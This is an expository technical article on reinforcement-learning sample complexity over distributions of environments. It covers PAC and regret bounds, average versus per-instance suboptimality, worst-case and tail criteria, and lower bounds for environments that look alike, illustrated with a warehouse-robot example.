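# Sample complexity of reinforcement learning over a distribution of environments with shared features

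## Learning in one environment and in many

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Its actions change the environment and earn rewards, and it tries to maximize its total reward over time. Sample complexity is the amount of experience the agent needs before its decisions are close to the best possible. Most of the theory measures this for an agent trained and used in the same fixed environment. In practice, people often train an agent in some environments and use it in others. For example, a robot may learn in simulators and then work in a real building. Theorists model this with a probability distribution over environments, and they often assume that the environments share a small set of descriptive features. The terminology and many of the rates for this setting come from the theory of a single environment.

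### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the finite-horizon version, which has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At each step, the current state and action determine a reward between 0 and 1 and the probabilities of the next state, regardless of what happened earlier in the episode.

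For example, a warehouse robot might work on a floor of 20 squares. It can move in four directions and has ten steps per episode, so S = 20, A = 4 and H = 10. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Pushing against a wall also leaves it in place. One corner holds a charging pad, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins on the pad.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state at every step. Its value is the expected total reward over an episode, here the expected number of steps on the pad. If the transition probabilities are known, the best value can be computed backwards from the last step. A robot on the pad with m steps left pushes against the wall and collects m. On the square beside the pad, with one step left, it can earn nothing. With two steps left it moves towards the pad,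 arrives with probability 0.9 and earns 1 on the last step, so the value is 0.9. With three steps left the value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.89. This recursion is the Bellman equation, and some policy without randomness is optimal from every state. The statistical problem arises when the agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate them from experience.

### The guarantee for one environment

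The usual guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learning algorithm returns a policy whose value is within ε of the environment's optimum. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, traces this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) form to Leslie Valiant's work on classification. For the robot, ε = 1 allows the policy to spend, on average, one fewer of its ten steps on the pad than the best policy would, and δ = 0.05 allows one training run in twenty to do worse.

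Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that needs SAH³/ε² episodes in any finite MDP, up to logarithmic factors. That rate is minimax, meaning no algorithm can beat its order on the hardest MDP of a given size. An episode contains H transitions (single moves from one state to the next), so the same rate is SAH⁴/ε² when counted in transitions. For the robot, this comes to 20 × 4 × 1,000 = 80,000 episodes, or 800,000 transitions, at ε = 1, and 8 million episodes at ε = 0.1. Earlier algorithms reached this rate only after a long warm-up. UCBVI (2017), the first to reach it, needed S³AH³ episodes, or 32 million for the robot, before its guarantee became optimal. Zhang and colleagues removed the warm-up for every ε up to H.

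*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a construction that explains the powers in the formula. The agent starts in a waiting state, chooses when to leave it, walks down a tree of states to a leaf, and takes an action there. All but one of the combinations of moment, leaf and action lead to a good state with probability one half and to a bad state otherwise. The remaining combination leads to the good state slightly more often. The good state yields a reward on each step of the final stretch, and the bad state yields nothing. The agent therefore faces something like HSA slot machines, one of them slightly better than the rest. Since the good state is worth on the order of H in reward, a machine that is better by ε in value has a winning chance only about ε/H higher, and it takes about (H/ε)² plays to tell it from the others. Multiplying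 this by the number of machines gives SAH³/ε².

If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the right moment to leave no longer matters, and the lower bound drops to SAH²/ε². The robot's floor doesn't change between steps, so the lower bound is of order 8,000 episodes for an algorithm that uses this fact. The figure of 80,000 applies to an algorithm that allows the floor to change from step to step.

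None of these figures should be read as a prediction, because the formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. For a problem of the robot's size at ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the bare formula gives half a million episodes, but the lower bound of Domingues and colleagues comes to a few hundred once its constant and log(1/δ) factor are included. The upper bound of Zhang and colleagues includes the fifth power of a logarithm, which multiplies the robot's count by about four million. The rates are good for comparing problems, because they show that doubling the number of states doubles the number of episodes and halving the tolerance quadruples it.

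Some authors scale rewards so that a whole episode yields at most 1. The robot's ε of 1 then becomes 0.1 and the rate becomes SAH/ε², which again gives 80,000.

### Regret

Learning can also be measured by regret, the sum over K episodes of the optimal value minus the value of the policy the learner played. Zhang and colleagues proved that the best achievable regret is of order √(SAH³K), or HK where that is smaller, since the loss in one episode is at most H. Regret therefore grows more slowly than K, and the average loss per episode shrinks.

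*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) converts a regret bound into a sample complexity bound by playing K episodes and returning one of the K policies at random. Its expected shortfall is the average regret, √(SAH³/K), which falls to ε when K = SAH³/ε². After 80,000 episodes the robot's regret is of order 80,000, or about one lost reward per episode.

Bounding the expected shortfall by ε is a weaker guarantee than bounding the shortfall by ε with probability 1 − δ. Chen and colleagues convert the first into the second with Markov's inequality, which divides the error by δ. Because the error falls only with the square root of K, the number of episodes grows by a factor of 1/δ², which is 400 at δ = 0.05. The lower bound grows only with log(1/δ), so this conversion is inefficient. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, use a more efficient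 method. They repeat, about log(1/δ) times, a procedure that succeeds with probability 2/3, and keep the policy with the highest average value. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns against converting regret bounds that are tailored to easy environments and much smaller than the worst case, because an agent can lose very little per episode and still lack the evidence to identify a good policy with confidence.

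### Online and generative access

The meaning of "sample" depends on how the agent gets its data. With online access, the agent has to play each episode from the start, so it can learn about a distant state only by reaching it. With generative access, it can set a simulator to any state and sample the outcome of any action.

For a single finite MDP, a simulator does not lower the order of the worst-case sample complexity, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but it does make the samples easier to collect. The robot has 800 combinations of square, move and step, so 800,000 transitions average 1,000 for each. With a simulator, it can divide them evenly. Online, it has to get that coverage through its own behaviour, and algorithms such as the one by Zhang and colleagues do so by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions the agent has seldom tried. Proofs that assume a simulator skip the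 exploration problem, so they are easier to obtain but less informative about an agent without a simulator.

### Features

A robot with a camera may have a million states or far more. With a million states, four actions and ten steps, SAH³/ε² is 4 billion episodes at ε = 1, so any useful bound has to replace S with something smaller.

A feature map φ assigns to each pair of state and action a list of d numbers. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study the linear MDP, in which the agent knows φ and the environment satisfies

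P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ and r(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩.

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The agent does not know μ and θ, which may differ from step to step. For example, when the entries of φ(s, a) are positive and sum to 1, the next state is drawn from one of d fixed distributions, chosen with the probabilities in φ(s, a). An environment whose states are a million camera images might need only five such distributions.

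To see why d takes over from S, let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s plus the expected value of following some policy afterwards, and let V be that policy's value from the next step on. Putting the two formulas in gives

Q(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ + Σ ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ V(s′) = ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, where w = θ + Σ μ(s′) V(s′)

and the sums run over all next states s′. Whatever the policy, Q comes down to d unknown numbers per step. Each transition carries information about w, and through w about states the agent has never visited.

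Jin and colleagues proved a regret bound that, according to Steier, implies a sample complexity of d³H⁴/ε² episodes. For d = 5, H = 10 and ε = 1, that is 1.25 million, compared with 4 billion for the camera robot without features. It is also more than the 80,000 for the 20-square floor, so features lower the bound only when SA is large. A finite MDP is a linear MDP with d = SA, one feature per pair, and in that case the 2019 bound is (SA)³H⁴/ε², far above the true rate. With generative access, Wang, Yan and Fan (2021) proved tight bounds in which the feature dimension replaces SA, in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model*.

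Usually the agent isn't given the right features. A low-rank MDP has the same factorised transition probabilities, but the agent has to learn φ as well as μ. Without some restriction, no algorithm can learn the model in polynomial time. In *Provable Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) use the common restriction, realizability, which means that the agent has a class of candidate functions that includes the true ones. Their bounds contain d, H and the number of actions, and the state space may be infinite.

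In the low-rank model, environments share features when they have the same φ. Cheng and colleagues study this case, with each environment having its own μ and rewards. The agent can then estimate φ using data from several source environments. In a new target environment, it starts with approximate features, and its problem resembles a linear MDP.

### Many environments

Let D be a probability distribution over environments. In the formulation of Ye and colleagues, the agent trains in environments drawn independently from D and then faces a new test environment, also drawn from D. The environments share the same states, actions and horizon but differ in transition probabilities and rewards. For the robot, D might be a population of warehouses whose floors are more or less slippery and whose pads stand in different corners. The robot's performance is now an average over D, and its loss can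 be measured against the best single policy for all the warehouses or against the optimal policy for each one.

The parameters that distinguish one environment from another are its context. An agent that sees the context can choose a different policy for each environment. It could learn each environment separately, but sharing what it learns across them can take far fewer episodes. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, study a favourable case in which M known reward functions share one unknown set of transition probabilities. They find a near-optimal policy for every reward function in about SAH³ log M/ε² episodes. For 100 reward functions, the factor log M is about 4.6, whereas learning each one separately would multiply the number of episodes by 100.

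If the context is hidden, the agent can find out which environment it is in only by acting. A robot in an unfamiliar warehouse that can't see the pad may have to walk to the wrong corner first. Ye and colleagues study this case. If the robot is not allowed to adapt during the test, it has to use the same policy in every warehouse.

The number of training warehouses needed to pick such a policy depends on how many policies there are to pick from. Suppose rewards sum to at most 1. If we test a single policy in n sampled environments, its average score lies within about 1/√n of its true average over D. If we test N policies, some will score well by luck, and the largest error we should expect among them grows to about √(log N/n). Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes about log N/ε² environments.

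Policies with action probabilities form an infinite class, so the covering number replaces N. It is the smallest number of policies such that every policy in the class is close to one of them. Ye and colleagues measure closeness by the largest difference in action probabilities over all states and steps. With this measure, the logarithm of the covering number is at most about HSA (800 for the robot) for the class of all policies in a finite MDP. For policies that depend smoothly on p parameters, it is about p.

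Sample complexity over a distribution thus has two parts, the number of environments and the number of episodes in each. Ye and colleagues bound both for a policy that comes within ε of the best single policy on average over D, with probability at least 2/3. The number of environments is of order log N/ε², where N is the covering number. The number of episodes per environment is at most of order H²S²A log(SAH)/ε². For the robot, with ε = 0.1 and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, this gives on the order of 80,000 warehouses and roughly 100 million episodes in each. (The 80,000 matches the earlier figure but now counts warehouses.) A controller with only five parameters would reduce the number of warehouses to about 500. Extra episodes cannot make up for too few environments. After a billion episodes in a single warehouse, the robot would have learned that warehouse's pad and floor almost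 perfectly, but nothing about how often pads stand in other corners.

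## What "suboptimal on average" can mean

With 80,000 sampled warehouses, the robot could find a policy nearly as good as the best single policy for all of them. With that policy, it may still collect much less reward than it would if it recognised its warehouse, or if it remembered what it had seen earlier in the episode. Whether a policy is suboptimal on average, and by how much, depends on which of these three cases we compare it with.

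### The benchmarks

Let V(π, M) be the value of policy π in environment M, and let E stand for the average over environments drawn from D. The agent doesn't see which environment it is in.

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current state and the step number alone. The best one on average has the value

Single(D) = max E[V(π, M)], where π is memoryless.

An agent with memory can also use the states, actions and rewards it has seen so far. The best policy in this wider class is the Bayes-optimal policy, and its value is

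Bayes(D) = max E[V(π, M)], where π may use memory.

The remaining benchmark gives each environment its own optimal policy:

Separate(D) = E[max V(π, M)].

Here the maximum is inside the average, so π may differ from one environment to the next.

Each of the three values is at least as large as the one before it. An agent with memory can ignore its memory, so the Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well as the best memoryless one. Any policy's value in each environment is at most that environment's maximum. This inequality still holds after averaging over D, so Bayes(D) can't exceed Separate(D).

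For example, suppose D contains two environments, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. An episode has ten steps and only one state, so the agent can learn about its environment only from its rewards. The action "left" gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and "right" does the opposite. A safe action gives 0.7 in both, so the agent learns nothing from taking it.

On average over D, left earns 0.6 per step, right 0.4 and safe 0.7. The best memoryless policy plays safe ten times, so Single(D) = 7. An agent with memory can go left first, then keep going left if it earned 1 or switch to right if it earned 0. It collects 10 in the first case and 9 in the second, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. Starting with right would give 9.4 and starting with safe 9.3, so Bayes(D) = 9.6. An agent that knew its environment would earn 10 in either one, so Separate(D) = 10. The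 always-safe policy is therefore suboptimal by 0 relative to Single(D), 2.6 relative to Bayes(D) and 3 relative to Separate(D).

The gaps between the benchmarks depend on episode length. The best memoryless policy loses 0.3 on every step compared with an agent that knows its environment. The agent with memory loses 0.4 on average at the first step and nothing afterwards. Over 100 steps, the memoryless policy gets 70, the agent with memory 99.6, and the agent that knows its environment 100. In a single-step episode, memory doesn't help, so the first two both get 0.7.

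They also depend on what we count as the state. If the state included the last action and its reward, a memoryless policy could go left and then choose its next action based on the result. The best memoryless policy would then earn 9.6 as well.

Despite its lower value, the best memoryless policy is a common target. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, call the search for it the Average Performance setting. Operations researchers study the same problem as the multi-model MDP, which has a finite list of possible models with a weight for each. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to blood pressure and cholesterol treatment, where published models of cardiovascular risk disagree. Each environment is a different model of the same disease, and the doctor needs one treatment plan that does well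 on average across them.

Su and Petrik (*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, 2024) consider only memoryless policies because such policies are easier to understand, analyse and deploy. They accept that policies with memory can do better in principle, but in their experiments the existing algorithms for policies with memory did worse than their memoryless one.

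Finding even the best memoryless policy for a known list of models is NP-hard, so no efficient exact algorithm is likely to exist. In an ordinary MDP we can work backwards from the last step, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. With several possible models, the best action can depend on the policy's earlier choices, because those choices affect how often each model leads to that state. Sample complexity bounds usually don't count this computation. The algorithm of Ye and colleagues for one fixed policy relies on a planning routine that finds the policy with the highest average value over the sampled environments.

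### Suboptimality in expectation and in instance

Ye and colleagues give names to two of the comparisons. A policy π is ε-optimal in expectation if

Single(D) − E[V(π, M)] ≤ ε,

and ε-optimal in instance if

Separate(D) − E[V(π, M)] ≤ ε.

The two left-hand sides differ by Separate(D) − Single(D), which doesn't depend on π. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call this difference the irreducible regret. In the ten-step example, the irreducible regret is 3 for memoryless policies. Always going left earns 6 on average, so it is suboptimal by 1 in expectation and by 4 in instance.

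The two definitions differ by a constant, so they rank policies in the same order. Su and Petrik use this fact to show that maximizing the average value also minimizes the average loss against each model's own optimum. However, a target can be attainable under one definition and not the other. With ε = 1, the always-safe policy succeeds in expectation, but no memoryless policy succeeds in instance, because all of them have a gap of at least 3.

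If the agent sees which environment it is in, the irreducible regret is zero, because the agent can combine the optimal policies into one ("left in the first environment, right in the second"), which earns 10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the regret is zero in this case for any finite collection of environments. The benchmarks are also close in the families that Malik and colleagues study. A single policy there comes within α of the optimum in each environment, so Separate(D) exceeds Single(D) by at most α.

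Between these extremes, the size of the irreducible regret has to be measured. Operations researchers call it the expected value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from knowing the true model before choosing a policy. *Modeling and Optimizing Resource Allocation Decisions through Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reports that, with 200 scenarios, it averaged 7.88% of the best single policy's value, and about 2% in the settings with the least to gain. In the ten-step example it is 3/7, or 43%. A guarantee in expectation is therefore nearly as good as one in instance for the problems in that study, but much weaker in the ten-step example.

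*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) defines "Bayes suboptimality" as the gap to each environment's own optimum, not to the Bayes-optimal policy, averaged over a prior distribution of environments and over the recorded data the agent learns from. This is suboptimality in instance with an additional average over the data. The always-safe policy has a Bayes suboptimality of 3, but its gap to the Bayes-optimal policy is 2.6. Bayesian regret also measures losses against each environment's optimum, then adds them up and averages them over D.

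### Why a fixed policy can fail in instance

Ye and colleagues prove that, for some collections of environments, every fixed policy falls short of optimality in instance by at least some positive constant. Their Proposition 3.2 uses m environments, each with one state, one step and m actions. In environment i, action i gives reward 1 and every other action gives reward 0, so the optimal value is 1 in every environment.

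Suppose D gives environment i probability pᵢ and the policy takes action i with probability qᵢ. The policy's average value is the sum of the products pᵢqᵢ. Because the qᵢ add up to 1, this is a weighted average of the pᵢ and can't exceed the largest of them. The optimal value is 1, so the gap in this instance is at least 1 − max pᵢ. With two equally likely environments, the policy loses at least half of the optimal value, and with a hundred it loses at least 99%.

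More training would not help. The proof doesn't limit what the agent knows about D, so the bound holds even for an agent that knows D exactly but not which environment it is in.

The proposition is narrower than it may seem. The gap is positive for every D that gives each of the m environments a positive probability, but its size depends on D. If one environment has probability 0.99, the policy that suits it loses only 0.01 on average. The gap of 1/2 occurs in hard cases where no environment dominates. The actions also have to be completely opposed. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence*, gives a similar example with two environments and two actions, where each action is rewarded in exactly one environment, and calls it an exaggeration of the real problem. Biedenkapp uses it to argue that people who train one policy on many environments should choose the distribution carefully, because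 the same action in the same state can have opposite results.

Finally, the episodes in the proof last one step, so the agent has no time to learn. Suppose instead that episodes last 1,000 steps and there are 100 equally likely environments. An agent with memory can try the actions in turn until one gives a reward. On average, it loses 49.5 steps of reward, about 5% of the possible total, while any memoryless policy still loses 99%.

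Because of this proposition, several papers give up the higher benchmark when the agent can't practise in the test environment. Ye and colleagues bound suboptimality only in expectation in that case. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for agents that learn only from recorded data. They reason that learning from recorded data is harder than learning by interaction, so the impossibility carries over.

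### Individual environments behind the average

A small average loss can come from a small loss everywhere or from a large loss in a few environments. For suboptimality in instance, Markov's inequality limits the second possibility, because the gap to an environment's own optimum is never negative. If the average gap is at most ε, then at most a fraction ε/c of the environments have a gap of c or more. For example, if the average gap is 0.5 out of a possible 10, at most one environment in ten can have a gap of 5 or more. The bound is exact for the policy that always goes left in the ten-step example, which has an average gap of 4 and loses all 10 in 40% of environments.

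Suboptimality in expectation has no such property, because a policy can beat the benchmark in some environments, and these gains can offset losses elsewhere. The best memoryless policy earns 7 in each environment. Always going left earns 3 more in the first and 7 less in the second, so its average loss is only 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1. If the safe action paid 0.6 instead of 0.7, always going left would be optimal in expectation, though it would still earn nothing in 40% of environments. We can recover a Markov-type bound by adding the irreducible regret to ε, but this requires a bound on that regret, and the result is weak if the regret is large.

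The units of reward matter too. Suppose we multiply all rewards in the second environment by 10. Going right then earns 4 per step on average, the safe action 3.22 and going left 0.6, so the best memoryless policy goes right every time and earns nothing in 60% of environments. The best action in each environment is the same as before, but the average now weights the second environment as if it were ten times as likely. Ye and colleagues and Malik and colleagues cap the total reward of an episode at 1 in every environment, which limits how much any one environment can affect the average. But an environment where the optimal policy earns only 0.01 still contributes almost nothing to the average gap, even if the agent fails there completely. Experimenters often rescale scores for each environment before averaging, and some report interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters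 of the scores.

Wang and colleagues show that averaging the environments first and then looking for a good policy in the result can also fail when recorded data carry no label for the environment they came from. Their example has two environments and three actions, and the data collectors mostly chose actions that worked in the environment they were in. In the pooled data, the first and third actions seem to give a reward of 1 every time, and the second seems to give 0. An agent that relies on these data picks the first or third action and gets an average reward of 0 over the two environments, while the second action would have given 0.5.

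### Worst cases and tails

For some purposes, such as safety, it is better to judge a policy by the environments where it performs worst. The simplest criterion is worst-case value, the smallest V(π, M) over all environments possible under D. Robust reinforcement learning maximizes it. Using this criterion doesn't require knowing the probabilities in D, but rare environments count as much as common ones. If the second environment in the ten-step example had a probability of one in a thousand, always going left would earn 9.99 on average, but the best memoryless policy for the worst case would still be the safe one, which earns 7.

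Su and Petrik describe policies from robust MDPs as generally too conservative, and Biedenkapp says the same of training against an adversary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares robust and Bayesian agents that learn from recorded data. The robust agent plans for the worst environment that fits the data, and the Bayesian agent plans for the average over those environments, weighted by their probability given the data. The paper proves that, under a certain condition, the Bayesian agent earns more reward in the true environment. The advantage appears when there is little data, or when the data come from behaviour that differs from the optimal policy.

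A second problem with worst-case value is that adding an environment where every action gives zero reward makes every policy's worst-case value 0, so the criterion no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. Worst-case regret avoids this by measuring the largest gap, across environments, between the policy's value and the optimal value in that environment. Regret here means the loss in one episode, not the sum over learning. The added environment has a gap of 0 under every policy, so it doesn't affect the worst-case regret.

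Worst-case regret is the objective in unsupervised environment design, where an adversary generates environments in which the agent's regret is large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use it against goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. In one example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in at most 1% of the training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner can be within 0.01 of the best average value, but it fails when people use it in mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

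Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the mouse sees the whole maze, a policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the smallest possible can't fail like this, because it is within 0.01 of optimal under every distribution over the same mazes. In their experiments, agents trained on a fixed distribution learned the wrong goal. Agents trained by regret-based methods were more robust, but some still learned it because these methods only approximately minimize worst-case regret.

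The guarantee weakens when the environment is hidden. A memoryless agent in the ten-step example can't get its worst-case regret below 3. Suppose we add an environment that the agent can recognise and in which it could easily earn 10. A policy that earns only 7 there has the same worst-case regret as one that earns 10, so minimizing worst-case regret gives no reason to improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) found this stagnation in experiments, with poor results in many environments, and proposed repeating the minimization on the environments where regret is below the maximum.

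Tail averages are a compromise between the average and the worst case. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean result over the fraction of environments where the policy does worst. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) uses CVaR at level 0.9 to mean the average over the hardest 10%, which other papers write as level 0.1. The table applies the criteria to four policies for the ten-step example, two without memory and two with it.

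| Policy | Value in each environment | Average over D | Average gap to the optimum | Largest gap | Mean over the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7 and 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Always left | 10 and 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Left first, then whichever pays | 10 and 9 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 9.2 |
| Left or right by coin toss first, then whichever pays | 9.5 and 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

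Going left first is better by 0.1 on average, but the coin toss is better in the worst case and in the tail because it spreads the loss from exploring over both environments.

Tail averages need more data because only the episodes from the worst-served environments count. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023), which trains meta-learning agents for the tail, calculates that using only a fraction α of the episodes multiplies the variance of each learning step by 1/α, which is a factor of ten for the hardest 10%. The paper's remedy is to sample hard environments more often during training, which requires control over which environments the agent trains in.

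Average return can improve with little or no improvement on the hardest tasks. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) tested a simulated robot that had to reach 80 randomly chosen destinations after a few exploratory moves. The standard method, MAML, had an average return of −21.1 and a return of −29.2 over the worse half of the tasks. DR-MAML, a variant that emphasises the hard tasks to improve performance on them, raised the average to −19.6 but the worse half only to −28.9. This implies that the better half rose from −13.0 to −10.3, so nearly all of the gain was on tasks the robot already did well. The 0.3 improvement in the worse half is well within the noise, since there were four runs and the worse-half figures had a spread of about 1.2 to 1.4.

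### Fixed lists, and agents that know D

Some problems have no distribution, only a fixed list of n environments, such as the same 100 warehouses that a company runs year after year. The usual measure is then the average gap between the agent's performance in each environment and that environment's optimum. The agent typically knows which environment it is in and may keep a separate policy for each, so a gap close to zero is attainable. This measure suits multi-task learning, which studies how much experience can be shared across environments. An average gap of ε still allows a gap of nε in one environment. For example, an average loss of 0.1 over 100 warehouses could mean that the robot earns nothing in one of them, if the most it can earn there is 10. The average is also no guide to performance in a 101st warehouse unless the list is a random sample from some D.

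When the agent meets new environments one after another, part of its loss is unavoidable. In the ten-step example, an agent that always tries right first earns 9.4 on average, which is 0.6 less than each environment's optimum. Even the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.4 on average, and this loss recurs in every new environment. The remaining 0.2 comes from not knowing D, and the agent can eliminate it by learning, after enough environments, that left is the better first guess.

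Meta-regret is the reward a learner loses by not knowing D, measured as the total reward of an oracle that knows D minus the learner's total reward, over all environments and episodes. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies meta-regret for environments in which the optimal value of each state and action is a linear function of shared features. Each environment's weights are drawn from a common Gaussian distribution, which the learner has to estimate.

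With n environments, K episodes in each, and a known spread of the distribution, they bound the meta-regret by H⁴S^(3/2)√(AKn), up to logarithmic factors, once n is larger than about H². Their bound on the oracle's regret is H³S^(3/2)√(AK) × n. It grows in proportion to n because even the oracle has to explore each new environment, while the meta-regret bound grows only with √n. The ratio of the meta-regret bound to the oracle's is H/√n, so for H = 10 it falls to a tenth after 10,000 environments. Ordinary regret would hide this progress, because its largest part grows in proportion to n.

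The measure depends on the choice of oracle. Zhou and colleagues use an agent that knows the true distribution and explores by Thompson sampling, meaning that in each episode it draws a plausible set of weights at random and acts as if they were correct. This is a sensible way to explore, but it isn't Bayes-optimal, so a learner can beat it. In their simulation of product recommendations, the learner did slightly better than the oracle. They attribute this partly to errors in computing the oracle's distribution and partly to a step in their algorithm that deliberately overstates the spread of the weights. Ye and colleagues instead compare an algorithm that doesn't know D with every algorithm that does, using the ratio of their regrets.

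## Impossibility proofs for environments that look alike

If two warehouses differ only slightly, a policy that works well in one should work well in the other. The simulation lemma, a standard result about single environments, makes this precise, but only for very small differences. Malik and colleagues proved that when the differences are somewhat larger, it can be practically impossible to find a policy that is optimal in every environment, even if one exists.

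### The simulation lemma

Take two environments with the same states and actions, in which an episode's total reward is at most 1. For every state and action, suppose the rewards differ by at most ξᵣ and the transition probabilities by at most ξₜ in total variation. (Total variation is the share of probability we would have to move to turn one distribution over next states into the other.) The lemma, in the form that Malik and colleagues use, is that every policy π satisfies

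|V(π, M₁) − V(π, M₂)| ≤ (ξᵣ + ξₜ)H.

The two terms come from differences in rewards and in the states reached. Along any fixed sequence of states and actions, the rewards differ by at most ξᵣ at each of the H steps, or ξᵣH in total. The agent may also end up in different states, with probability at most ξₜ per step and so at most ξₜH over the episode. Since the total reward is at most 1, this changes the expected total by at most ξₜH.

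A policy that is optimal in M₁ is therefore within 2(ξᵣ + ξₜ)H of optimal in M₂. The factor of 2 arises because this policy may do worse in M₂ than in M₁, while M₂'s best policy may do better in M₂ than in M₁. We can scale the robot's rewards so that each of the ten steps on the pad earns 0.1. If moves succeed with probability 0.9 in one warehouse and 0.901 in another, then ξₜ = 0.001 and a policy that is optimal in the first is within 0.02 of optimal in the second, so we could train in either warehouse. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the lemma's bound on the difference in value is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is no help because all values lie between 0 and 1.

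The bound is loose for differences that large, but differences can still matter a great deal once they reach about 1/H. Suppose the robot starts on the pad and, in one warehouse, stays there and earns 1. In the other, it slips off for good with probability 0.1 after each step and earns 0.65 on average, about a third less. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use a similar pair of environments to show that their improved bound is exact when each step's reward is limited. They explain that earlier bounds are loose because their proofs count new probability errors at every step, so the total can exceed 1. They also show that the classical bound is the best linear one for small errors.

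### The lower bound

For larger differences, we need some other reason to expect that one policy can serve all environments. An obvious choice is to assume that such a policy exists. Malik and colleagues call a distribution D *weakly proximate* (their term is Weak Proximity) if it satisfies two conditions:

- All environments share their states and actions, and any two of them differ by at most ξᵣ in rewards and ξₜ in transition probabilities.
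- A single deterministic policy comes within α of the optimal value in every environment, measured from the starting state.

Their conference version gives the example of a robot that can complete each task at any of several goals, only one of which is the same in all tasks. In the warehouses, each building would have several charging pads, one of them always in the same place, and going to that pad would be optimal in every building.

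They also assume that each environment is easy to solve on its own. Every state-action pair has d known features, and each environment has an optimal linear policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of its features, with separate weights for each step, and takes the action with the highest score. A known algorithm finds such a policy in about A × H^k queries, for some fixed k. The learner has generative access. Each sample from the simulator counts as one query, and drawing a new environment from D uses no queries.

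Theorem 1 (2021) shows that all this help is not enough. For every k ≥ 3 there is a distribution with ξᵣ of order 1/H, ξₜ = 0 and α = 0, so that the transitions are identical and the shared policy is exactly optimal. Each environment is deterministic and the known algorithm solves it exactly. Yet any algorithm needs on the order of

min(A^H, 2^d)

queries to find, with probability at least 1/2, a policy whose average value over D is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's. An efficient algorithm would need a number of queries polynomial in A, H and d.

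Here some fixed policy does well in every environment and the difficulty is finding it, whereas in Proposition 3.2 of Ye and colleagues no such policy exists.

### How the tree hides the shared policy

The proof uses a binary tree in which each state is a node and the two actions lead to its two children. In an example with H = 100 and k = 3, the top half of the tree gives no reward. By level 50 the tree has split into about 560 trillion branches, each of which is a tree with 50 more levels.

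One leaf of the tree, chosen at random and kept secret, is the shared goal, and the branch containing it is the special branch. In every environment, the path to the shared goal gives a total reward of 1. Each ordinary branch also contains a path with a total reward of 1, but its position depends on the environment. In environment 1 it leads to the branch's leftmost leaf, in environment 2 to the next leaf, and so on. D is uniform over these environments.

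The payments are spread over the last 29 steps, at 1/29 each, so any two environments differ by at most 1/29 in the reward for any state and action. Differences of order 1/H are enough to hide the shared path because a path can include a number of payments proportional to H, and these can add up to the whole value of an episode. Differences far smaller than 1/H could not add up to much over 100 steps, and the simulation lemma would apply.

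A single environment is easy to solve because every branch contains a path that gives a reward of 1. The learner picks any branch, queries the roughly two million states on the level where rewards begin, and finds one that gives a reward. It then follows the rewards down to the leaf.

The rewarding leaf in an ordinary branch changes from one environment to the next, so a path that avoids the special branch has an average value over D of at most 2/H, or 0.02. The path to the shared goal has an average value of 1, so the learner has to find the special branch to come within 1/4 of it. Queries in the top half return zero, and the ordinary branches are copies of one another, so the learner has to search the branches even though the simulator lets it query them directly. Drawing more environments doesn't help, because the learner still has to look inside the special branch to see that its rewarding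 path is the same in every environment.

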